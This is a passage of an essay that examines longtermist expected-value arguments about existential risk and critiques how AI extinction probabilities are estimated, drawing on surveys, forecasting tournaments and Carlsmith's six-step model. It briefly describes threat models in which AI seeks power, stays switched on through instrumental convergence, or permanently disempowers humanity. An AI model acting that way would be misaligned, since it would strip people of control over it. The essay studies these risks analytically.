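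Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested Parfit's prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), using a catastrophe that killed 80% of people instead of his 99%. In the basic version, only about 23% of participants thought the greater difference was between killing 80% and killing everyone. The share rose to 44% when the victims were zebras, and to 47% when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. The researchers concluded that people usually think about the immediate deaths and overlook the lost future. But about half of participants still disagreed with Parfit even when they read that humanity would recover from the smaller catastrophe and go on for a very long time. A large majority agreed with him only when they read that this long future would also be far better than the present.

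### From a billion years to a sum

*Astronomical Waste* (2003), by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, estimates how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. If each star could support ten billion people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at once. A century has about three billion seconds, so every second of delay in settling the supercluster means losing more than 10¹³ potential lives. If computers powered by the stars could run simulated human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

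Bostrom concluded from this that reducing existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential, matters more than developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would waste at most 1% of the available time, while extinction would waste all of it. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

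A decade later, Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, applied the same reasoning to a future in which nobody leaves the Earth. He supposed that the planet could support a billion people for a billion years. If each person lives for 100 years, the number of future lives is:

1,000,000,000 people × 1,000,000,000 years ÷ 100 years = 10¹⁶ lives

Now suppose a government can either save a billion people from certain death or reduce the chance of extinction by one in a million, say from 10% to 9.9999%. The expected value of the reduction is:

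10¹⁶ lives × 0.000001 = 10¹⁰ lives

By this calculation, a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of extinction is worth ten billion lives, so the government should let the billion people die. In 999,999 cases out of a million, the reduction would make no difference to whether humanity survived, and the billion people would have died for nothing. The calculation also treats creating a future life as equal to saving a present one, and it assumes that if humanity escapes this danger, it will last the whole billion years.

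Bostrom's figures for a future of simulated minds are far larger. He put the number of possible lives at 10⁵² or more, gave this estimate a 1% chance of being right, and considered reducing the risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point". He concluded that this reduction would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. But 10⁵⁰ expected lives multiplied by 10⁻²⁰ is 10³⁰, so he understated his result by a factor of ten billion. A puzzled reader raised the problem in the forum post *Help me understand this expected value calculation*. The error doesn't change Bostrom's conclusion, which is a little worrying, because readers have no sense of whether a result of this size is reasonable.

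### What can $100 buy?

The Oxford philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) give the most careful version of the argument in *The case for strong longtermism*. They defend the view that the most important feature of what we do today is its impact on the far future. Their benchmark is malaria bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

They assumed at least a 0.1% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe in the coming century, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. Multiplying these gives a reduction in risk of 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000. Each $100 reduces the risk by one in a trillion, which is worth 100 lives if 10¹⁴ people are still to come.

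Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate of the number of future people is at least 10²⁴. The estimate is an average weighted by probability, and a 0.01% chance that humanity fills the Milky Way would add 10³² people to it, so it depends almost entirely on the most extravagant scenarios. For readers who distrust this, they repeated the calculation with 10¹⁸ people and with 10¹⁴, the number who would live if humanity stayed on Earth for a million years with ten billion people per century. The table shows how many lives $100 would save on each estimate.

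| Use of $100 | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ future people | 10¹⁴ future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making AI safe | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets (lives saved now) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

In the last column, bednets do better than asteroid detection and slightly better than preparing for pandemics. Only AI safety beats them, and Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that they have no hard quantitative evidence for its cost-effectiveness. Someone who expects humanity to stay on Earth for a million years therefore has to rely on the table's least certain estimate to justify choosing longtermist work over bednets.

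Even if every figure is right, the argument doesn't show that a society should spend everything on the future. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, point out that the standard arguments establish only a minimal version of longtermism. The next billion dollars may be best spent on AI safety when few people work on it, but it doesn't follow that the thousandth billion would be too.

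### "Mere ripples"

In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom listed disasters that included both world wars, the Black Death and AIDS. He wrote that they were tragic for the people affected, but that for humankind as a whole even the worst were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Émile Torres, a philosopher who once supported longtermism and became one of its fiercest critics, has often quoted the phrase as evidence that the view dulls people's sympathies.

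With "tragic but distinguishable", Kahn also acknowledged a tragedy and then measured it. But he wanted readers to see a great difference between 20 million deaths and 40 million, and that difference almost disappears on Bostrom's scale. Bostrom's 2013 paper includes a graph of the world's population on which the world wars and the Holocaust "scarcely register". He used it to make the fair point that past disasters are a poor guide to how bad extinction would be. But the Holocaust is hard to find on the graph because births elsewhere offset the deaths in the total, and nobody thinks those births made up for the murders. Bostrom also wrote that such disasters had not determined humanity's long-term fate, which is too confident because the Second World War gave us nuclear weapons.

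Torres turned Bostrom's arithmetic into a choice between two buttons. One stops a billion people from being electrocuted, and the other very slightly reduces the chance of an existential catastrophe. Torres takes it as obvious that a decent person would press the first, and fears that someone who would press the second might also commit an atrocity for the sake of the future.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that strong longtermism does not justify atrocities. They think the rule against something like mass killing may be absolute or nearly so, and that people can almost always find another way to do a similar amount of good. They suggest that France could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror. This is a reasonable answer about killing, but it doesn't address Torres's second button, because whoever presses it kills nobody and only fails to rescue. Bostrom's own safeguard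 is weaker. He describes minimising existential risk as "at best" a rule of thumb, because there are other moral aims, but he doesn't say when they should take priority.

### Objections to the whole approach

Some critics think longtermists miss what matters however carefully they calculate. In 2015, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan reviewed *Doing Good Better* by MacAskill, a leader of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. In a passage reprinted in e-flux's *Stop the robot apocalypse*, she objected that the book avoids diagnosing global inequality and uses the word "oppression" just once. She also wondered how anyone would calculate the expected value of becoming an anti-capitalist revolutionary. Alice Crary makes a similar complaint about longtermists' focus on the far future in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023). She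 argues that they judge the world from such a distance that they lose sight of the political and economic arrangements that harm people now.

Their criticism applies well to the table above, which treats safety as something philanthropists can buy. If competition is driving companies to build dangerous AI, a law might reduce the danger more than a billion dollars of research, and nobody has estimated what passing it would cost per life saved. But a reformer with limited time also has to guess which reform would do the most good. Some effective altruists took Srinivasan's review seriously, and *Thread for discussing critical review of Doing Good Better* called it some of the most thoughtful criticism from outside the movement in some time.

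Kieran Setiya, a philosopher at MIT, questioned a more basic assumption in *The New Moral Mathematics*, his review of MacAskill's later book, *What We Owe the Future*. He discusses the common intuition that creating a happy person does not in itself make the world better. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favour "making people happy, but are neutral about making happy people". Anyone who agrees can remove the 10¹⁶ future lives from Bostrom's sum and still consider extinction dreadful, but mainly for the people it killed.

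MacAskill replies with an example about having children. Suppose a couple could have no child, have a child now with a good life, or wait and have a different child with an even better life. If creating a happy person is neutral, having either child is just as good as having none. Having the first child would then have to be just as good as having the second, but the second would have a better life. Taurek's view had the same logical problem with saving four people or five. Philosophers who hold on to neutrality have to deny that two options are equally good whenever each is just as good as a third.

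Another possibility is that the future matters, but not in proportion to the number of people in it. Long Now Boston, a group that promotes long-term thinking, drew attention to Setiya's review alongside the view that "size doesn't matter in itself" and that we should care about continuing the human story. Someone who holds this view can work hard to prevent extinction, because it would end the story. But they have no reason to think a future with 10¹⁶ people is a million times as valuable as one with 10¹⁰, so they can't justify letting a billion people die by multiplying a small probability by the number of future lives. City Journal also quotes Setiya as writing that morality "rests on our common humanity, which AI cannot share". If he is right, that is a reason to leave out the simulated minds in Bostrom's largest figures.

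In *Democratising Risk* (2021), the existential risk researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp asked who gets to decide such questions. They argued that a small, unrepresentative group had built its own vision of a high-technology future into the field's basic definitions. Bostrom's classification supports their argument, because he counts it as an existential catastrophe if humanity survives but never comes close to the greatest control over nature that technology could provide. By that definition, a billion years of peaceful, contented farming would be a disaster comparable to extinction. Many people would disagree, and would be surprised to learn that an estimate of "existential risk" included it.

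### What if the danger continues?

David Thorstad, a philosopher who has worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count as much as present ones. He thinks the longtermist sums go wrong anyway. Many longtermists believe that existential risk is very high, and Toby Ord puts it at one in six for the next century. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad points out that if the risk stays high, humanity won't last long enough to have all those descendants. With a constant risk of 20% per century, the expected number of further centuries is:

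0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4

This greatly reduces the result of the worked sum above. If humanity survives this century, it can expect four more, so survival now is worth five centuries in total. At a billion lives per century, reducing this century's risk by one in a million is worth 5,000 lives rather than the ten billion calculated earlier, and the government should clearly save the billion people. Even removing this century's risk completely would add only one century to the expected total, because the next would be just as dangerous.

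Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, works backwards from Bostrom's figures to the level of risk they require. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk in each century would have to be below about two in a million, around 100,000 times lower than the roughly 20% that many longtermists believe we face now.

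Longtermists can avoid this result if the present danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that a civilisation goes through a "time of perils" after it becomes able to destroy itself and before it learns to prevent that. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.01%. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is then worth 160 centuries of human life. But if the dangerous period lasts for 50 centuries, the same reduction is worth about a tenth of one century, because humanity has only about a one in 70,000 chance of surviving the period.

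Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon. Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that as societies grow richer they will spend more on safety and less on consumption, as some have done to reduce pollution. Thorstad answers that most of the danger comes from new technology, which will keep advancing, and that governments have little reason to pay for safety that mostly benefits other countries and later generations. He does not address the suggestion that a superintelligent AI could end the dangerous period, which is a large omission if AI is the main danger.

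The best reply to Thorstad is that nobody knows what the risk will be. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a response to his work, quotes Nick Beckstead's remark that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low probability of lasting a billion years. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% per century, but gives a 1% chance that it will soon drop to one in a million. The 1% chance adds about 10,000 centuries to humanity's expected survival, while the other 99% adds about four. So Thorstad's argument works against longtermists who are certain that the risk will stay high, but most are not.

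Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden raise a newer objection in their chapter *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2025). They argue that in standard population models, other ways of helping people can do as much for the long run as preventing extinction, because people saved today may have children and grandchildren too. If the population grows at a fixed rate, saving 1% of people makes every later generation 1% larger, which is worth as much as reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Saving a billion of today's 8 billion people would then be worth far more than reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million. But if the population always returns to the number the Earth can support, saving them has no such lasting effect, and the original comparison stands.

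### Pascal's wallet

Beckstead's reply again relies on a very large but unlikely payoff, and Bostrom himself has shown how people who act on such payoffs can be exploited. In his *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to reward him. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger therefore offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life, which is worth 100 days on average, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

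Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" if it requires people to give up a guaranteed benefit for any chance, however small, of a sufficiently large one. Greaves and MacAskill compare saving a thousand people for certain with taking a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a thousand times as many people on average, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand will die. They admit that it seems at least permissible to save the thousand, and count this among the weakest points in their case.

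They also argue that a large society can avoid the problem. By their estimate, $1 billion spent on AI safety has a one in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. That is ten times the risk of dying while cycling 35 miles, and we don't consider it fanatical to wear a helmet. But one person who gives $10,000 has only a one in ten billion chance of preventing a catastrophe, and we ignore risks that small every day.

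Hayden Wilkinson goes further and accepts fanaticism, arguing in *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022) that the alternatives are worse. Suppose you can save a thousand people for certain. A 99% chance of saving ten thousand seems better, and a 98% chance of saving a hundred thousand seems better again. If you keep multiplying the number of lives by ten and the probability by 0.99, the odds fall to one in a trillion after about 2,750 steps. Anyone who prefers the certain thousand to that last gamble must hold that at some step a tiny loss of probability outweighs a tenfold gain in lives, or give up transitivity.

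Wilkinson adds that if people reject fanaticism but keep some other plausible principles, the right choice can depend, strangely, on how much good there already is in the universe. They might have to find out how happy the ancient Egyptians were before deciding whether to take a gamble that couldn't affect the Egyptians.

These are real problems, and no theory of rational choice avoids all such problems. But the argument also gives fanatics a reason for caution, because it commits them to obeying the mugger unless they can show that his story is too unlikely to justify handing over the wallet. Most people will be more certain that Pascal should keep his wallet than that every step in a chain of 2,750 is an improvement.

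### Counting only people now alive

A government can avoid these arguments by leaving future generations out of its calculations. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that longtermism "overshoots" because it would require extreme sacrifices from living people for minute reductions in risk, which no democracy would accept. They instead use the cost-benefit analysis that American officials already apply to road safety.

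Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley propose measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They judge that these would reduce the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since 5 billion is at least five-ninths of the world's population, each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that is 181,500 expected lives saved. At $7 million per life, the Department of Transportation's lowest value, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive.

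This is an ordinary argument for buying insurance, and readers can accept it without any view about the far future. Its weak point is the assumption that the measures would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend this figure by asking readers to imagine thousands of worlds like ours and agree that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. They think 0.5 is closer to the truth. But on these conservative assumptions, the measures cost more than they are worth if the real reduction is below about 0.06 points.

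Comparisons with other charities depend even more on such guesses. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, a forum post, estimates that work on AI risk saves a living person for about $375, compared with $4,500 for bednets. But if Greaves and MacAskill's deliberately cautious figures are right, $1 billion saves 80,000 of today's 8 billion people on average, or one for every $12,500. A tenfold error in a guess matters a great deal when only the living are counted, because the numbers are no longer astronomical.

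Leaving out future generations can also make a high risk of extinction look acceptable. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones considered an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. In his simplest model, with a fixed population, people should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth more to them than ten years of consumption. Jones estimated that it is now worth about six, and the figure rises as people get richer and care less about buying more. If their satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, they should run the AI for 40 years. By then they would be 55 times richer if they survived, but the total risk of extinction would be about one in three. If the satisfaction from extra consumption falls off faster, they should stop after four or five years, with a total risk of about 4%.

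Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers longer lives instead of greater wealth. He assumes that the average living person has 40 years left, and that a superintelligence could cure ageing and keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If launching the superintelligence kills everyone at once with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy whenever:

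(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97%. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation, and points out that 170,000 people already die every day.

The 97% figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If a superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. Many people also care more about the near future. If they value each year 3% less than the one before, the highest acceptable risk in the 1,400-year case falls to about 44%.

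Bostrom doesn't recommend launching at a risk of 97%, because waiting could make the AI safer. Suppose the risk is 50% today and research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year. After one year, the chance of success rises from 50% to 55%, which is well worth the wait. The simple model assumes that about 2.5% of people die each year, so after roughly nine years, the deaths from waiting another year outweigh the gain in safety. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the population a year, so the simple model overstates the deaths from a short delay about threefold.

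The paper surprised readers who knew Bostrom for arguing that safety was worth ten million years of delay. But he had already written in 2003 that someone who cares only about existing people should put more emphasis on speed, since many of them will otherwise die of old age before the benefits arrive. This time he leaves future generations out of the count, and he says he may never write the version that includes them.

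In 2026 the economics blog Marginal Revolution shared the abstract of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* without objection, but the mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, called the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A commenter on LessWrong expected people to quote the surgery comparison in favour of acceleration and forget that the calculation leaves out almost every moral and practical problem. The reply was that ethics is complicated and that it helps to study one part at a time. Bostrom had advised readers against "fixating too much on all the specific numbers" when he posted the paper on the forum.

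That advice is sensible, but readers may well remember the 97% and forget what it means. At that level of risk, everyone would accept almost certain immediate death in exchange for a 3% chance of living 1,400 years, much as Pascal gives up his wallet for a reward he will almost certainly never receive. The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A heart patient can refuse an operation without stopping anyone else from having one, but a company that launches a superintelligence decides for everybody, including people who would rather keep their 40 years.

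## How AI extinction probabilities are made, and how precise they are

Bostrom's 97% is the highest risk of extinction that, on his assumptions, living people should accept. To apply it, a reader also needs an estimate of the actual risk. Published estimates come from surveys of AI researchers, forecasting tournaments and well-known individuals, and they range from less than one in ten thousand to near certainty.

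### Surveys of researchers

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. For the 2023 round, it emailed people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them (about 15%) replied. Some estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" within the next 100 years. Their mean answer was 14.4% and their median was 5%.

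The two averages differ because a few very high estimates can raise the mean a great deal. If nine researchers say 5% and a tenth says 95%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%, an estimate none of them gave. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents to the same survey gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

That last figure is a range because AI Impacts randomly assigned people different versions of the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a version with no time limit got a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Another version asked only about extinction or disempowerment that happens because humans cannot control AI. This is just one of the ways AI could bring about such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than all of them together, yet the median answer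 was 10%. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual was being inconsistent, but it is hard to take a group's 5% very seriously when a narrower question gets 10%.

The researchers' dates for advanced AI varied even more with the wording. They gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked about machines taking over every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2116. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

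Many AI researchers also haven't studied the arguments about extinction. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. This idea is about as central to the case for AI risk as deterrence is to nuclear strategy. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to learn them.

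AI Impacts ran another round of its survey in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". The figures that journalists quote therefore date from when GPT-4 was the best public model.

Newer surveys are smaller, and most respondents were already worried about AI. The choice of respondents can make the estimate high or low. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for people working on existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard averaged 50.5% before the speakers began. The organisers had adapted the question from the 2023 survey but asked people to assume that AI development continues unimpeded, which probably raised the answers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a survey in which three-quarters of respondents gave more than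 a 10% chance that highly capable AI would lead to something extremely bad, like extinction. Epoch AI describes them as roughly "junior AI professionals" with views common in the AI safety community.

### Forecasting tournaments

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. The 169 participants, a mix of superforecasters and specialists, made forecasts alone, then argued about them in teams. The institute couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so on long-range questions it paid participants partly for predicting each other's answers.

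The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI specialist gave it 3%, about eight times as much. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left alive. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of the world's people, the medians were higher, at about 2% for superforecasters and 12% for AI specialists.

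Individual forecasts differed far more than these medians do. Among superforecasters who gave any chance at all to AI extinction, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest. Months of discussion did little to narrow the differences. In a follow-up in 2023, the institute recruited 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned. The sceptics' median for extinction by 2100 moved from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. But when they considered the next thousand years, and counted outcomes such as a collapse in population or well-being as well as extinction, the sceptics said 30% and the concerned group said 40%. Much of their disagreement was about how soon AI might do terrible harm, which can't be seen from a single figure for 2100.

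By 2025, 38 of the shorter-range questions had been settled, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of that happening by then, and specialists 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

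Faster AI progress is a good reason to raise the superforecasters' 0.38%. They more than quadrupled their figure for extinction when they assumed that AI as capable as humans would arrive by 2070, which would take it above 1.5%. But this doesn't show that the specialists' 3% is the better estimate. Both groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, because both did badly on other topics, such as the cost of green hydrogen. The institute also found almost no correlation between how accurate people had been in the short run and how likely they thought extinction was.

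Newer panels have said little about extinction. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute questioned a standing panel of experts and superforecasters about AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an average expert estimate of an 11% chance that by 2040 AI will matter as much as the rise of humans did, but it has no estimate for extinction. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, keep an extinction estimate up to date. According to the updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), in March 2026 they put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points.

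| Who answered | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by AI by 2100 | 0.38% | |
| AI specialists, 2022 | Extinction by AI by 2100 | 3% | |
| Metaculus users, 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction by AI by 2100 | | about 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment by AI within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Existential risk summit, 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
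| Harvard audience | Extinction or disempowerment by AI, if unimpeded | 40–60% | 50.5% |

### Individuals

Lists of famous people's odds are the most popular source and the least reliable. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes one that runs from less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy. It puts Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin at 10%; AI researcher Yoshua Bengio at 20%; Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI from human feedback, at 46%; and Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks at over 80%.

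Some of these entries are misleading. LeCun declined to give an exact figure and said only that an asteroid was more likely to wipe us out. Christiano's 46%, from 2023, was his estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance that most humans would die in that period at 20%. He also warned that, without any new evidence, he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after.

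Averaging such a list creates another problem, because the people on it have heard one another's numbers. Geoffrey Hinton, who calls all such estimates wild guesses, said in 2024 that his own was above 50%, but that he quoted 10% to 20% out of respect for colleagues who thought the danger was smaller. That adjustment is sensible, but if a journalist then averages Hinton's quoted figure with his colleagues' figures, their opinions are counted twice and his own has much less weight.

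Many people give a number only because someone asks for one. Neel Nanda, who had once declined to give an interviewer a figure, later put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. A minimum suits him better than an exact figure because he can be confident that the risk is too high without knowing exactly how high it is.

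### Five per cent, or one in 15 million?

The Forecasting Research Institute also ran an experiment in which it asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause. One group answered with a percentage, and its median was 5%. Another group answered with "one in so many" odds and was given examples of very unlikely events for comparison. Its median was about one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

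The experiment changed two things at once, so it can't show whether the odds or the examples made the difference, though both probably did. People who answer in percentages tend to think in whole numbers, and the smallest one above zero, 1%, is already an enormous probability for human extinction. Someone who has just read about the chance of being struck by lightning will have much smaller numbers in mind.

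In a discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee thought it would be weaker for tournament participants, since specialists mostly had views already and superforecasters are used to converting between odds and percentages. This is plausible, but the institute didn't run the same test on the participants, and AI Impacts' respondents were also specialists, yet their median doubled when the wording changed. The employee acknowledged that researchers know very little about how people forecast low probabilities.

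Researchers can also misdescribe what a survey question measured. In the first wave of the institute's new panel, experts predicted what share of the panel would later say that AI progress had been "rapid". The average prediction was 23%. The institute at first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The two differ because someone who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected the wording after readers complained, as a comment on *Introducing LEAP* describes.

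### The charge of spurious precision

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case against AI extinction odds in 2024, in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. They argued that a probability can be based on past cases, a theory or a forecaster's record on similar questions, and that AI extinction odds are based on none of these. Nobody disputes that there are no past cases. As for theory, astronomers can use an asteroid's orbit to calculate the chance that it will hit the Earth, but there is no comparable theory of how a given AI system would behave once it was far more capable than people.

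Even a superforecaster's excellent record is little evidence that they can tell a one-in-a-hundred chance from a one-in-a-million chance, because the Brier score, the usual way of scoring forecasters, hardly penalises mistakes about very small probabilities. It penalises a forecast by the square of its error. A forecaster who says 1% when the true chance is one in a million is wrong by a factor of 10,000, but loses an average of only 0.01², or 0.0001 points. One who says 30% when the true chance is 20% is wrong by a factor of 1.5, but loses 0.1², or 0.01 points, a hundred times as much.

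Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, goes further, calling p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and saying that combining experts' hunches only produces "a single baseless number". She also writes that experts guess no better than the rest of us. The tournament's results on short-range questions suggest otherwise. Educated members of the public did much worse than the experts, and the median of all participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical participant's. Combining forecasts helps when people's mistakes differ and cancel out, but it doesn't correct mistakes they all share, which are the main worry when nobody has any experience of the event. Shendruk's case is stronger when she quotes the 2023 survey's own paper, which says there are signs that AI researchers "are not accurate forecasters across the range of questions we ask".

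Cosmos Institute borrows the philosopher Alan Hájek's argument that even a personal degree of belief depends on what the event is compared with. Extinction from AI looks unlikely if AI is compared with earlier technologies, because none of the thousands that people have invented has killed everyone. The risk looks high if AI's arrival is compared with that of a more intelligent species, since the Neanderthals and every other kind of human died out after ours spread. Both comparisons are reasonable, and nobody has a rule for choosing between them.

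The essay also argues that nothing could prove these numbers wrong. If someone puts the chance of extinction at 30% and we survive, they can say that survival was always more likely. One dry day doesn't disprove a 30% forecast of rain either, but we can check a weather forecaster's long record. The essay argues instead for claims that could be proved false, such as that a certain kind of training makes AI systems deceptive. It adds that no model connects such findings to a probability of extinction.

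The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to build such a connection in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he first circulated in 2021. He broke the danger into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

1. By 2070, people can build AI systems that plan and act as capable agents (65%).
2. They have strong incentives to do so (80%).
3. It is much harder to build such systems safely than to build unsafe ones that people still want to use (40%).
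4. Some of these systems seek power in ways that do over a trillion dollars' worth of damage (65%).
5. They end up permanently disempowering nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. This is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying these gives:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

So Carlsmith arrived at about 5%, though he later raised this to more than 10%. His method answers part of the complaint, because evidence can bear on each step. Progress since 2021, for example, has made the first step look much more likely. But the total is still very imprecise. If each of the first five estimates is 10 percentage points too low, the total should be 12%, and if each is 10 points too high, it should be under 2%. Few people could say whether the right figure for step three is 40% or 50%. Reviewers of the report gave totals ranging from 0.00002%, from David Thorstad, to more than 77%.

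### What does the number assume that people will do?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose estimate of the chance of doom is given as above 95% on most lists, dislikes being asked for one. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he says that people use the number like an astrological sign, and that most of them lack the training to state it meaningfully. His first objection is that a useful probability of doom has to be conditional on what people do.

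Suppose two people both give a p(doom) of 20%. One thinks the risk is 40% if governments do nothing and zero if they sign a treaty, and that the two are equally likely. The other thinks the risk is 20% whatever governments do. Only the first has a reason to campaign for the treaty, but their p(doom) doesn't show that difference.

In a comment at AI Snake Oil, Malcolm Sharpe points out that if astronomers were certain to find and deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance of extinction by asteroid would be close to zero, but it would be absurd to dismiss the astronomers on those grounds. With asteroids, we can easily set human action aside and ask how often they would hit if nobody intervened. AI has no such natural baseline, since it exists only because people build it. Even apart from any concern about extinction, companies try to make AI controllable because customers want products that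 do as they are told.

Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. Their answers would immediately distinguish the two people above. But other forum users asked whose policy he meant, and how close to zero the risk would have to fall before extinction counted as prevented. To answer the second question, people would need to give a probability.

Critics on LessWrong add that p(doom) is vague. Some people think AI might well kill 99.999% of us and keep the rest for study, but say their p(doom) is about zero because humanity would survive. That would leave 80,000 of 8 billion people alive, so the 2022 tournament wouldn't have counted it as extinction either.

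They also call the number fatalistic. If a man tells his wife there is an 8% chance they will divorce within five years, she may wonder how committed he is, and the chance may rise because he said it. Similarly, some people give low odds of doom because they expect humanity to see the danger and slow down, but a listener who hears only the odds may conclude that slowing down is unnecessary. Others reply that most people can forecast the outcome as they would the weather, because their own choices barely affect it. That is true, but it doesn't excuse the head of an AI company or a government, whose decisions have a large effect on the outcome.

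### What words leave out

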